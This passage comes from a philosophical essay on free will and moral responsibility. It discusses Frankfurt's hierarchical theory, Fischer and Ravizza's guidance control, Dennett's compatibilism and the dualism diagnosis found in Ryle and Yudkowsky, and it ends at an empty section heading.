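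He then describes three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his craving and struggles against it, but always loses. He has a desire to take the drug and a desire not to, and he wants the second to be his will. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but has no preference about which of them moves him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade.

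Frankfurt's account makes sense of a case that is awkward for Hobart's claim that the self cannot be a slave to its own wishes. The unwilling addict says, understandably, that the force that makes him take the drug is not his own. According to Frankfurt, the addict has identified himself with his desire to refrain and withdrawn from his desire to take the drug. The desire that defeats him and the volition it defeats are both part of his psychology, so we can make sense of his defeat without positing a self outside his desires.

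Frankfurt explains freedom of the will by analogy with freedom of action. Someone has freedom of action if she is free to do what she wants, and freedom of the will if she is free to have the will she wants. The unwilling addict lacks freedom of the will, and so does the willing addict, because his craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. But Frankfurt holds that the willing addict takes the drug "freely and of his own free will" and may be responsible for taking it, because he acts on the will he wants. Responsibility therefore requires only that the agent act on a will he wants to have, while freedom of the will also requires that he be able to have a different one.

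Frankfurt thinks his account is neutral about determinism, since earlier causes could determine that someone has the will she wants. He also thinks it explains why freedom of the will is worth having and why animals lack it, and he doubts Chisholm's theory can do either. Chisholm held that in a free action the agent herself, rather than any earlier event, causes something in her brain. Frankfurt calls this a miracle, and asks why a rabbit could not perform one when it moves its leg and why anyone should care about being able to.

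### The regress and the implanted volition

Gary Watson raised the best-known objection in *Free Agency* (1975). He asks why a person could not be a wanton about her second-order volitions. These are themselves only desires, so adding them to a conflict seems to add more conflicting desires without showing which are truly hers. If a second-order volition is hers only because she has a third-order desire to have it, she needs a fourth-order desire to make the third-order one hers, and so on.

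Frankfurt had foreseen the difficulty and answered in 1971 that a decisive commitment to a desire "resounds" through all the higher levels, so that no further question about it arises. Watson finds this arbitrary. He argues that if the commitment is what matters, the levels are unnecessary, because a person can commit herself directly to a course of action. At the station, Anna is more likely to ask what she should do with the wallet than which of her desires should move her. Watson therefore distinguishes what a person values from what merely moves her, and holds that she acts unfreely when her desires move her against her values.

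Frankfurt gave a fuller answer in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987). He compares a person who commits herself to a desire to someone who checks a sum. She could keep checking forever, but if she stops because she is confident the answer is right, her stopping is not arbitrary. A person's commitment is wholehearted if she makes it without reservation and is not divided about which side she is on. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), he added that a wholehearted person is satisfied with her desires, meaning that she has no tendency to try to change them. Satisfaction is not a further desire or judgment, so it does not need support from a higher level.

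This stops the regress but makes identification less significant. Someone might have no tendency to change her desires because she is exhausted or depressed, and that would hardly show that the desires are especially her own. Frankfurt needs her satisfaction to come from some understanding of herself, which is hard to add without returning to something like Watson's values.

Another objection concerns where higher-order desires come from. Suppose a neurosurgeon secretly gives Anna a desire to keep the money, a wholehearted second-order volition to act on that desire, and complete satisfaction with both. She keeps the money and has exactly the will she wants. Frankfurt accepts that she could be responsible. He says that if someone else deliberately caused a willing addict's addiction, both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking, though neither is solely responsible. Likewise, if two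 people simultaneously flick two switches, either of which would turn on a light, each is fully responsible for its going on.

The comparison shows that one person's responsibility need not reduce another's, but it does not establish that Anna is responsible, because neither person at the switches has tampered with the other's mind. Taylor (2010), in *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes*, argues that identification is not sufficient for responsibility. Incompatibilists use manipulation cases to argue that determinism is no more compatible with responsibility than the surgeon's manipulation is. Frankfurt's theory is more plausible as an account of a person's relation to her desires when she acts than as a complete account of responsibility.

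### Action as guidance

Wantons act even though they lack freedom of the will, so Frankfurt also needed an account of action that does not require a person's capacity for self-criticism. He gave one in "The Problem of Action" (1978), which argues against the causal theory associated with Davidson. On that theory, a movement is an action if the agent's beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. But they can also cause a movement in the wrong way. In Davidson's own example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and this desire unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His desire causes him to loosen his grip, but loosening it is not an action.

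Frankfurt distinguished actions from mere happenings by whether the agent is guiding the movement while it is going on, as Speaks (2009) explains in *Objections to Davidson's early causal theory*. He thought it a mistake to look for the difference in what came before the movement. A movement is purposive if something stands ready to correct it when other forces interfere. Carafa notes that when a person's pupils widen in fading light, Frankfurt counts this as purposive but not as an action, because the person does not guide it. When the agent does guide a purposive movement, Frankfurt calls it an intentional movement. An intentional action is an intentional movement that the agent performs more or less deliberately and self-consciously.

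An agent can guide a movement without intervening in it. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction, and so never brake or turn the wheel. He is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to intervene. Speaks suggests that a causal theorist could require beliefs and desires to keep causing the movement until it ends, and could identify guidance with this continuing causation. The coasting driver is a difficulty for this proposal, since gravity alone is moving the car.

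Frankfurt's other main example is a spider. When a spider walks, it moves its legs. If a child ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the legs move but the spider does not move them. Steward (2022), in *Animal Agency*, compares this to the difference between a person who raises her arm and a person whose arm someone else lifts. As reconstructed in the lecture slides *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, the argument is that the contrast is the same in spiders and humans, and since spiders do not form intentions or deliberate, intention and deliberation cannot explain the contrast in humans. Steward argues that people also act when they scratch an itch or fiddle with their jewellery without thinking about it, although they may not have intended or even wanted to. These cases count against the objection that the contrast is not the same because human action is different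 and more sophisticated.

If Frankfurt is right, agency is much wider than free will. The spider has agency but no second-order volitions, and nobody would hold it responsible for anything. The unwilling addict guides the needle to his arm, even though he wishes he could defeat the desire behind the movement. So an argument that determinism removes free will would not show that it removes agency. Frankfurt also says that when we act, the activity of the mechanism that corrects our movements *is* our guidance of what we do, so we don't operate it from outside. This fits easily into a physical world, but it leaves him with no clear explanation of why the mechanism that steadies Anna's hand counts as her guidance while the one that widens her pupils does not.

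The account also creates a difficulty for the example of Jones and Black. Di Nucci points out that if Black took over Jones's brain, Jones would no longer be guiding his movements, so by Frankfurt's own standard the killing would be Black's action and not Jones's. Frankfurt therefore has not described someone who could not have avoided killing. Di Nucci also considers a milder intervention, in which Black changes only the decision and leaves Jones to carry it out, like a passenger who grabs the wheel at one exit and then lets the driver continue. Jones would then guide the killing, but it is doubtful that the decision would be his. Fischer can reply, as in the dispute about flickers of freedom, that an alternative in which Jones loses control of his body is still too slight to explain his responsibility.

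### Guidance control and responsiveness to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Mark Ravizza build a theory of responsibility on the 1969 argument. They distinguish regulative control, which is the ability both to do a thing and to do otherwise, from guidance control, which requires no alternatives. In one of Fischer's examples, Sally takes a driving lesson in a car with dual controls and steers it to the right. If she had shown any sign of going another way, the instructor would have steered it to the right himself. Sally could not have made the car go anywhere else, but she still guided it. Fischer and Ravizza hold that responsibility requires only guidance control.

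For them, guidance control has two conditions. The mechanism that produces the action must respond to reasons, and it must be the agent's own. By "mechanism" they mean the process that actually leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. To test whether it responds to reasons, we hold that process fixed and ask what it would lead to if the reasons were different. If Jones would have left Smith alone had he learned that the police were waiting outside, then his deliberation responds to reasons. Black is irrelevant to this test because he is not part of the process that actually produced the killing.

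Fischer and Ravizza do not require the mechanism to respond perfectly to reasons, because then nobody would be responsible for acting against their better judgment. The agent must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, and these must include some moral reasons. They require much less of her ability to act on them. In at least one possible situation, the same mechanism must lead her to do otherwise because she has a sufficient reason to. This helps explain why we do not blame small children or people with severe delusions, a question Hume left largely unanswered. They may do exactly what they want, but they do not recognise reasons in the required way.

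Mele objects that responding to a reason in one possible situation is not enough for responsibility. He imagines a man with such severe agoraphobia that he cannot leave his house even for his daughter's wedding, though he would run out if it were on fire. Fischer and Ravizza's test seems to imply that he is responsible for missing the wedding. They could say that a fire would trigger a different mechanism, but then they need a principled way to tell when two mechanisms are the same. They have no general method for this and rely on intuition.

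Even in a deterministic world, it can be true that a mechanism would have responded differently if the reasons had been different, just as it can be true that Anna would have kept the wallet if she had chosen to. But Fischer and Ravizza do not use such conditionals to show that a determined agent could have done otherwise. They think an agent could be responsible even if the Consequence Argument proved that she could not have done otherwise. Fischer calls this position semicompatibilism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes him and Ravizza with the compatibilists who deny any connection between the freedom to do otherwise and moral responsibility.

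Fischer and Ravizza require that the mechanism be the agent's own in order to handle cases like the neurosurgeon's. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, usually as they grow up. They come to see, based on evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for what they do. Anna has not taken responsibility for a mechanism that a surgeon secretly installs in her overnight, so she lacks guidance control when she acts on it. A more thorough surgeon could also make Anna see herself in the required way, but Fischer and Ravizza suggest that this view would not rest on the right kind of evidence. Taylor denies that either guidance control or Frankfurt's identification is sufficient for responsibility.

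## Dennett on agency in a deterministic world

Frankfurt and Fischer assume that people's desires and reasons help explain what their bodies do. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), a student of Ryle's at Oxford, argued throughout his career that this would remain true even if we had a complete account of the nervous system. Suppose neuroscientists could explain every step of Anna's walk to the owner's house by the firing of nerve cells. Her concern for the owner might then seem unnecessary to the explanation, but on Dennett's view it would still help explain the walk. He wrote an early statement of this view partly in reply to Norman Malcolm.

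### Malcolm's argument from mechanism

Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, imagines a theory of the nervous system that explains and predicts, without mentioning purposes, every human movement except those that outside forces produce. He calls the view that such a theory is true "mechanism." Suppose the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof and he climbs a ladder to fetch it. We would ordinarily say he climbed because he wanted the hat and believed he needed the ladder to reach it. According to the theory, he climbed because his nervous system was in a certain state, and bodies like his always move that way in that state.

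Malcolm thinks the two explanations differ in kind. The neural explanation relies on a law of nature, that a certain neural state produces a certain movement, which experiments could refute. The connection between aim and action holds because of what the words mean. If nothing hindered or deterred the man and he still did not climb, we would conclude that he was not really trying to get his hat. No discovery about nerves could refute this connection, though one could show that it never applies to anyone.

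Malcolm believes that mechanism would show this. He argues that if neural states are sufficient for the climb, the man would have moved as he did "regardless of his desire or intention". Nobody would ever do or say anything for a reason, including asserting mechanism. He concludes that nobody can coherently accept mechanism about himself, though he grants that mechanism might still be true. In a postscript, he admits that he is not entirely convinced and hopes his paper will provoke someone to show that the two kinds of explanation are compatible.

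The weak step is the word "regardless". A neural state can be sufficient for the climb even if the man would not have been in that state without wanting his hat. If his intention supervenes on his brain, his brain would have been different without the intention, and he might have stayed on the ground. Malcolm rejects a version of this reply in which the intention is identical with the neural state, because he finds the identity unintelligible, but supervenience does not require identity.

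### Three stances

Dennett's reply, *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), starts with the kind of case that makes Malcolm's view tempting. A man seems unable to say the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects unconscious hatred, and a layman suspects a bet. Then a neurosurgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of his brain, which discredits both explanations. Dennett thinks that because this is a case of breakdown, it misleads us into inferring that a physical explanation always rules out an explanation in terms of reasons.

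Dennett compares three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, we work out its next move from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle but would be absurdly laborious. In practice, people use the physical stance mainly for faults, as when they predict that an unplugged machine will do nothing. From the design stance, we assume that the computer works properly and predict its move from its program. From the intentional stance, we predict that it will make a reasonable move, given the aim of winning and the information it has. Dennett calls something an intentional system if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well.

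The stances differ in what they assume. If someone asks whether a desk calculator will give 108 as the product of 18 and 6, we can multiply the numbers on paper and say yes, assuming that the calculator is well designed. If they add that they have just dropped it, we can no longer rely on that assumption and have to examine the parts. Examining them doesn't assume that the calculator is broken, and if we find that it will display 108, that answer is still correct. Similarly, a physical explanation of Anna's walk does not assume that she acted for a reason, but it does not imply that she didn't.

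Dennett concedes that the fear of mechanism has some basis. The wasp *Sphex* leaves a paralysed cricket at the edge of her burrow, inspects the inside, and then drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. On one occasion this happened forty times. Her routine looks intelligent until we learn how rigid it is. Dennett accepts that every finite mechanism, including a human brain, must fail to respond sensibly to some situation, but he thinks this implies only that people are imperfectly rational, as we already knew. A short mechanical explanation, like that of a knee jerk, does show that no reasoning was involved, but an explanation that fills twenty volumes of fine print does not necessarily show this.

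Dennett also argues that arguments are causes, since they make the air vibrate and change the listener's brain, so he rejects the thought that one can argue with a person but not with a causal chain. He thinks it matters how a cause has its effect. If someone creeps up behind Anna and yells "flinch, please!", she will flinch, but not because she has understood the request and agreed to it. Dennett says the shout short-circuits the usual route. For him, responsibility depends on whether influences reach a person as information or by a short circuit.

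This gives Dennett an answer to the neurosurgeon case that troubled Frankfurt's theory. Suppose a surgeon implants in Tom the belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. If Tom is otherwise rational, he will drop the belief as soon as somebody asks for the brother's name and nothing comes to mind. If he insists that he is an only child *and* has a brother, the surgery has damaged his reason and we excuse what he does. If the surgeon has also supplied a name and childhood memories, we have to ask whether a reasonable person taking normal care would have discovered the fraud. Dennett treats desires similarly. An implanted desire that no argument could shift excuses Tom, but he is responsible for keeping one he could give up on reflection. This verdict draws finer distinctions than Frankfurt's, although some people will still want to excuse Tom for a desire he never had a chance to refuse.

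### Causes and controllers

In *Elbow Room: The Varieties of Free Will Worth Wanting* (1984), Dennett argues that before worrying about whether we have free will, we should ask which powers we would be worse off without. We want to be able to weigh options, act on our conclusions and learn from our mistakes. If determinism leaves us these powers, he sees no reason to regret lacking a more mysterious one. He also thinks that people fear determinism partly because they picture it as a hostile agent, such as a puppeteer or an invisible jailer. Unlike a puppeteer, who is frightening because he has plans for the puppet, the past has no plans for anyone.

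In his Amherst Lecture, *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) uses remote control and ballistic trajectories to separate control from causation. In his sense, a controller can steer a thing into whichever of its normal states the controller wants, which usually takes information about how the thing is behaving. Someone flying a model aeroplane by radio sees it drift and corrects it, whereas someone who throws a stone causes its flight but cannot correct it after letting go. If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 led to Anna's decision, but nothing in 1900 could notice her wavering at the station and steer her back. Anna could notice it herself and make herself think about the owner.

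The biologist Jerry Coyne rejects this distinction. In *Dan Dennett and Sean Carroll on illusions, consciousness, free will* (2020), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, he considers someone who signs a mortgage because his family wants the house. Coyne counts this pressure, and every other influence on the decision, as "neural coercion". But if every cause is coercion, we can no longer use the word to distinguish a man who signs because he loves his family from one who signs at gunpoint. A better objection is that a designer with perfect foresight could arrange Anna's whole life in advance and then leave her alone. He would be more like the stone-thrower than the pilot, yet many people would still think that he, not Anna, was in charge.

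In his later work, Dennett connected control with degrees of freedom, an engineer's term for the independent ways something can vary. A door has one, because it only swings on its hinge, while a human arm has several. Thought and language add vastly more, because a person can adopt any of countless plans. In his memoir, which CAS-Group (2025) quotes, Dennett calls free will an achievement of people who have learned to control their many degrees of freedom, not a metaphysical feature. In the Amherst Lecture, he describes it as a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself, which depends on neither determinism nor indeterminism.

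In the lecture, Dennett also discusses a remark by Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and critic of free will, that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. Dennett agrees, but adds that loving one's strings includes protecting them from anyone who would take hold of them. This requires keeping some of our thoughts private, just as a poker player hides her cards. He thinks many people have inflated this sensible wish for privacy into a wish to be absolutely unpredictable, which free will does not require.

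*Elbow Room* also argues that responsibility does not require alternatives. Martin Luther supposedly said, when he refused to recant, "Here I stand, I can do no other." Dennett observes that Luther was taking full responsibility, not making an excuse, and meant that his conscience made any other course impossible. Unlike Frankfurt's case of Jones, the example needs no hidden intervener, because Luther's own reasons rule out the alternative.

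An incompatibilist can reply that Luther could have recanted but was unwilling to. The libertarian philosopher Robert Kane grants that Luther may have been unable to recant, but thinks he was responsible only if he had formed his character through earlier choices he could have made differently. Luther's example therefore counts against the claim that every responsible action needs an alternative, but it does not show that someone could be responsible without ever having had one.

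### Avoiding harm in a deterministic world

In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett tries to separate determinism from inevitability. His main illustration is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is at the next step, a cell with exactly three will be on, and every other cell will be off. The starting pattern and this rule fix everything that follows. Steward's *Determinism and Inevitability* (2006) explains and criticizes Dennett's use of the game.

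Yet some patterns on the grid are useful to treat as objects. A "glider" is a pattern of five cells that moves across the screen. An "eater" can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. Enthusiasts who want a construction to last add an eater where a glider would otherwise do damage, rather than calculating the fate of each cell. Dennett argues that a deterministic world can therefore contain things that avoid harm. Any harms they avoid are avoidable, or "evitable", so he concludes that determinism does not make everything inevitable.

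Dennett imagines an objector, Conrad, who says that real avoidance means changing what was going to happen. Dennett replies with an example in which Anna sees a baseball flying at her face and ducks. We would naturally say that the ball was going to hit her and she avoided it. In a deterministic world, it was never *really* going to hit her, but only because seeing it would make her duck. Her ability to avoid the ball therefore helps explain why it missed.

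Steward raises two objections. First, incompatibilists say that whatever *does* happen in a deterministic world is inevitable, so a blow that never lands is not a counterexample. Second, even if "inevitable" originally meant "unavoidable", it can also mean that, given the past and the laws, nothing else could have happened. Anna's ducking was inevitable in this sense.

Dennett's argument works better against fatalism. In the Reason interview *Pulling Our Own Strings*, he calls fatalism "determinism with you left out". He even claims that determinism gives us more freedom. Someone who has to cross a field in a thunderstorm would be better off if lightning followed a pattern, because she could time her run. This is true, but she only needs reliable patterns, which a world with some chance in it can also have.

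### The program that could have castled

If a deterministic world leaves room for avoidance, it might also leave room for a useful sense of "could have done otherwise". Christopher Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, start from an example by the philosopher J. L. Austin, who missed a short putt and insisted that he could have holed it, with conditions "as they precisely were". Taylor and Dennett think that Austin misdescribed his own claim. To find out whether a golfer could have holed a putt, we consider a range of situations similar to the actual one. If the range is too wide, even a hopeless golfer "could" have holed it, because he might have had years of lessons. But they see no good reason to narrow the range to situations identical to the actual one, from which we would learn only that he missed.

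Taylor and Dennett's main example is a computer on which two chess programs play each other repeatedly. The games vary because the programs use a pseudo-random number generator, which calculates its digits by a fixed rule. In a passage that Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes, they point out that restarting the computer would produce exactly the same series of games.

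In a simplified version of the example, programs A and B each miss a chance to castle, a move that brings the king to safety, and each goes on to lose. If "could" concerns only identical situations, neither program could have castled, but a programmer who reads the code finds a difference between them. Program A listed castling among its possible moves, calculated what would follow and scored it just below the move it made. With a different digit from the generator, or a slightly longer search, it would have castled. Program B has a bug that removes castling from its list, so no such small change would have led it to castle. We naturally say that A could have castled and B could not. This distinction explains why A castles in other games and B never does. The programmer can also use it to decide what to repair, which is the way A scores positions and the bug in B's list of moves.

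Taylor and Dennett think a truly random generator would give A no more opportunities than a pseudorandom one, because no ordinary observer could tell them apart. *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* objects that encryption experts can, and that with quantum randomness the restarted computer would not repeat its games. Both points are correct, but true randomness would not make A a better chess player or give it a move that was not already on its list.

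Steward raises a different difficulty. Facts about similar situations show what Austin *would* or *might* have done, but when he says that he could have holed the putt, he is claiming an ability that he had on the actual green. This seems right, but it does not undermine the chess example, because the routine for castling is part of A's actual code, and the similar games are evidence of what that code can do.

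### "Could" as part of choosing

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a similar account in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), where he asks why anything that makes choices would need the idea of "could". A simple planning program starts with a description of the present situation and a list of actions. It works out where each action would lead and marks each resulting situation as reachable. Then it compares the reachable situations and selects the action that leads to the best one. The program has to mark the situations before it selects an action, since it cannot compare options it has not identified. It must therefore mark as reachable many situations that it will never bring about.

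On this view, Anna thinks "I could keep the money" because, in deliberating, she has marked keeping it as something that would happen if she chose it. The thought is not a prediction, and she need not be ignorant of physics to have it. A deterministic process can carry out all these steps. In the *Reason* interview, Dennett draws on a similar distinction that Gary Drescher, another AI theorist, makes between a "situation-action machine", which follows rules that link each situation to a response, and a "choice machine", which works out what would happen if it did various things and selects an action according to how much it values the results.

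Yudkowsky's account explains why deliberators think of several futures as open, but they can be wrong about which ones are. Someone who doesn't know that a door is locked may count leaving the room among her options. An option can also be unavailable even though it would follow if the person chose it, as with Danielle, who cannot bring herself to want the blond puppy. So an account of deliberation explains where the idea of "could" comes from, but not yet when a person is really able to do something.

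### Whether this "could" changes the subject

Coyne complains in *Once again with free will* (2016) that his dispute with compatibilists is largely about words. He says Dennett may call the complexity of the brain's programming "free will", just as the British may call a cookie a biscuit. Brincker writes in *Evolution Beyond Determinism* (2015) that many other critics consider Dennett a hard determinist who has kept the old vocabulary.

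Fischer (2003) makes a more careful objection in a review of *Freedom Evolves*. He agrees with Dennett that responsibility is compatible with determinism, and that scientists often have good reason to ask what could happen in roughly similar conditions. But he argues that when we think about our own freedom, we picture several paths continuing from our actual past under the actual laws of nature, not from roughly similar conditions. A benefit at the end of a path is a reason to take that path only if we can reach it from our actual situation.

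Dennett replies that this narrower kind of possibility is useless. Exactly the same circumstances never recur, so no investigation could reveal whether something else might have happened in them. He thinks his critics must explain why we should care. He seems to be right where explanation and repair are concerned, since the programmer loses nothing by ignoring the question. But we don't think that program B *deserves* anything for its failure. When we blame a person, we often want to know whether it was fair to expect her to do better then, not only whether she can do better next time. The chess example gives Dennett a good account of competence, but he still needs to argue that competence is enough for blame.

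### Whether agency depends on the observer

Another objection draws on Dennett's own claims, made in 1973, that choosing a stance is a decision rather than a discovery and that the intentional stance can succeed whether or not a thing really has beliefs. If Anna is an agent only because it is convenient to treat her as one, her agency seems to be a useful fiction.

Dennett argues that we choose whether to look for a pattern, but not whether we will find one. In *Daniel Dennett on Minds, Patterns, and the Scientific Image* (2020), an episode of the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, he imagines a Martian who can predict everything from the motions of particles. A woman learns by telephone that her husband is bringing his boss home and will buy wine on the way. She and the Martian both predict that two people will arrive within half an hour with a bottle. The Martian has had to calculate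 every turn of the car, and cannot understand how she made the same prediction with so little information. She relied on what people want, believe and say. Dennett tests whether such a pattern is real by asking whether one could make money betting on it.

This is a good reply to the charge of fiction, because nobody could win such bets consistently if the pattern were not there. It does allow very simple things to count as agents, and Dennett is willing to treat even a thermostat as one that "wants" to keep a room warm. But he requires more for moral responsibility. In 1973, he distinguished the intentional stance from a personal stance, which adds moral commitment. A hunter can predict a tiger's movements by asking what it wants without treating it as a person, and there is nothing monstrous about dismantling a chess computer. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett says that moral responsibility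 requires beliefs and desires about one's own beliefs and desires, and that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue showed little sign of having any. This condition is close to Frankfurt's. The betting test does not settle whether beliefs and desires help to produce behaviour or only summarize it, which is what worried Malcolm.

### Whether this is enough control

Kane thinks Dennett leaves people too little control. In a deterministic world, Anna may control what she does with the wallet, but she does not ultimately control the character and aims that lead her to do it. Taylor and Dennett quote Kane's definition of free will as the power to be the "ultimate creators" and sustainers of our own ends, and his view that we want free will because we want ultimate responsibility.

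Taylor and Dennett reply that determinism does not stop people from being causes. They distinguish what was sufficient for an event from what was necessary for it, which we tend to confuse. If determinism is true, the exact state of the world in 1900 was sufficient for Anna to return the wallet. But it was not necessary, because she would also have returned it in many similar worlds with slightly different pasts. If she would have kept the wallet without deciding to return it, then her decision was necessary, and it is a better answer to what caused the wallet's return than the state of the world in 1900.

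This gives Anna credit for the return, but Kane also wants her to be the source of her aims. Dennett thinks that nobody could be their source in an absolute sense, and that nobody needs to be. He compares responsibility to mammals, which emerged gradually from ancestors that were not mammals. We need not identify the first mammal to accept this, even though "every mammal had a mammal for a mother" seems to imply that there were always mammals or never any. Responsibility can emerge in the same way, without a moment of self-creation. Children do not choose their parents or their first teachers, but as they grow up they become able to examine their values and answer for them. Dennett thinks we demand a moment of self-creation partly because we imagine the self as a small inner controller, separate from the processes that make up a person.

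The comparison shows that a real difference can have a gradual origin, but it does not remove the worry about luck. A child who learns good judgment and one who does not may both owe the result to circumstances that neither controlled. In Dennett and Caruso (2021), *Just Deserts*, the free will sceptic Gregg Caruso raises this objection and concludes that nobody ever truly deserves praise or blame. In the abstract of a talk for CMU Humanists' *Carl Sagan Fest* (2018), Dennett argues that moral responsibility is a status that cultures have evolved and maintain, like money or ownership, and is no less real for that. Money shows that a status can be real because a society maintains it. But societies have also maintained unjust statuses, such as slavery, so Dennett still needs to show that holding people responsible is fair to those who had bad luck.

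## The argument that the conflict assumes a self outside physics

Dennett's suspicion that people imagine the self as a small inner controller is part of a longer line of argument, the dualism diagnosis. Its defenders claim that determinism seems to threaten agency only because people unknowingly picture the agent as separate from the physical process. If Anna stood outside her brain while the laws of nature ran it, she would have lost control of her body to something else. But if she is the living creature whose brain weighs the rent against the owner's loss, there is nothing else to lose control to. The diagnosis is also meant to cover people who deny having souls, since people can reason from a picture they would reject if asked about it.

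### Ryle's ghost in the machine

Ryle called Descartes's view "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine" and argued that it rests on a category mistake, the error of treating something as belonging to one logical type when it belongs to another. In his example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories, and then asks where the University is. He expects another institution of the same sort, but the University is the way everything he has seen is organised. Ryle thought that philosophers who treat the mind as a second thing alongside the body make the same kind of mistake.

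Ryle also traced the problem of free will to Cartesian dualism. On his account, Descartes and his successors saw that mechanics could not describe the difference between intelligent and unintelligent behaviour, but they kept its framework. They described the mind as another thing, made of different stuff, with different kinds of causes and effects. Ryle says that this turned minds into "spectral machines". Philosophers then had to worry that minds would run as rigidly as other machines, so that nobody would deserve praise or blame. For Ryle, the problem was how to reconcile this picture with the obvious fact that intelligent human conduct is unlike the workings of a machine. According to Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Ryle at first considered making free will the subject of his book.

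Ryle admitted that Descartes was not the only source of the picture. Descartes was restating older theological doctrines of the soul, and Ryle writes that the bogy of predestination came back as the bogy of determinism. This complicates the diagnosis, because people worried about whether God's decrees left them free before anyone thought of the body as clockwork. The fear therefore cannot have begun with seventeenth-century mechanics. A defender of the diagnosis could reply that predestination also sets the agent against an outside power. But this would show only that both fears involve an outside power, which is not obviously the same as assuming an immaterial self.

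In a later chapter of *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle argues that mechanical laws do not threaten agency. He imagines a scientist who knows nothing about games and is allowed to see a chessboard only between moves. The scientist works out the rules and, when he meets the players, pities them because unbreakable rules govern every move they make. The players reply that the rules keep a bishop on the colour it started from but do not determine whether they move it or how far. Similarly, Edward Gibbon may never have broken a rule of English grammar in *The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, but those rules did not determine what he wrote.

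The analogy is weaker than it looks because the rules of chess leave many moves open, whereas under determinism the laws and an earlier state of the world together entail each move. Ryle's billiards example has the same problem. He says that someone who knew the mechanics of the balls could predict where they would stop after a stroke, but could not predict the next stroke, which depends on the player's skill and plans. But the player is physical too, so in a deterministic world a forecaster who knew the state of the player's brain and everything that could affect it could in principle predict the next stroke as well. Ryle's example leaves the player out of the physics, even though he rejected Cartesian dualism. This objection does not affect the more modest point that Dennett later made against Malcolm, that a physical explanation of a move does not by itself rule out the player's reasons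 for it.

### The Cartesian Theatre

Dennett thought Ryle was attacking errors that everybody can scoff at once they are pointed out but few people avoid. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he argued that materialists make them too. Many people who reject souls still imagine a place in the brain where all sensory information comes together, and where a conscious observer watches it and gives orders. Dennett called this imaginary place the Cartesian Theatre. He argued that the brain has no such centre, and that positing one explains nothing because the observer would need perception, memory and judgment of its own.

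The picture matters for free will because it allows the self to shrink, as Dennett explained in an interview with the psychologist Susan Blackmore. When someone raises her arm, she naturally imagines one part of her brain sending a signal and the arm moving in response. When she thinks about why she raised it, she imagines a store of reasons elsewhere in her brain, where she has looked for some good ones. At each step, something that was part of her becomes equipment she uses, until she is only a point. Dennett warned that someone who makes herself "really small" can "externalize virtually everything", and he advised making oneself big instead.

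We can reasonably explain a mind by dividing it into parts, as we do with anything complicated. A mechanic who explains a moving car by describing its engine, axles and wheels still believes that the car is moving. The mistake is to assign each ability to some part of the brain and then reserve the word "I" for whatever remains, which controls nothing because it has no abilities.

### "Me" and "Physics" as rival causes

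Yudkowsky (2008), in *Thou Art Physics*, thinks that when people hear that physics fixes the future, they imagine a diagram in which two separate causes, "Me" and "Physics", compete to determine one effect, "Future". If Physics determines the Future completely, nothing is left for Me to do. Yudkowsky would instead put Me inside Physics. He thinks the mistaken diagram implicitly makes some arguments seem more reasonable than they are, though people do not hold it as a philosophical belief.

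He also explains why the error is so persistent. Anyone can see that a hand is made of fingers, thumb and palm, so nobody asks whether the hand picked up the cup or only the fingers did. It is harder to see that a person is made of atoms, because too many levels of organisation lie between the two. Parts at the higher levels are easier to recognise. If someone told Anna that her desires, plans and actions determined what happened to the wallet, and that she did not, she would see at once that these are parts of her.

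Yudkowsky also makes a stronger claim, which he calls "Requiredism", that control requires determinism, or at least patches of it. For Anna to return the wallet because she wants to, her decision has to follow from her thinking, and her legs have to follow her decision. In utter chaos, either would happen only by luck. He adds that a soul would not change this. If her mind were in something other than her brain, her choices would still have to depend on what that thing was like. Ryle had similarly argued that there would be no place for purpose if mechanical laws did not govern everything, since planning depends on predictability, and nobody could play billiards skilfully if the balls moved at random.

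These arguments show that control requires order, but reliable patterns are enough, as in Dennett's example of the thunderstorm, and they do not require determinism. *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"* (Dennett, 2017) gives an example of control in spite of chance. A space pirate will spare the world if someone answers three questions correctly, using yes and no buttons for the fingers or yes and no pedals for the feet. Before each answer, a random quantum event determines which set she must use. Even Laplace's imagined intelligence could not predict her movements, yet she saves the world because she knows the answers. The chance does not affect which answer she chooses, so the example does not help libertarians. But even the link between her knowledge and her answer need only be very reliable, so Yudkowsky needs a further argument to get from lawful order to determinism, even in patches.

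### "Physics did it, so I did not"

The dualism diagnosis is most persuasive when applied to particular arguments. The argument that Anna did not produce her walk because physical processes did requires the added premise that Anna is not among those processes. Without that premise, it is no better than arguing that an orchestra did not play the symphony because the musicians did. Yudkowsky finds the same inference in press releases announcing, based on a brain scan, that your brain, not you, makes your choices.

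A physicalist could support the conclusion with a different premise, that only the most basic physical things cause anything and whatever they make up causes nothing. This premise leads to the exclusion argument, which does not involve a soul.

### "My brain decided before I did"

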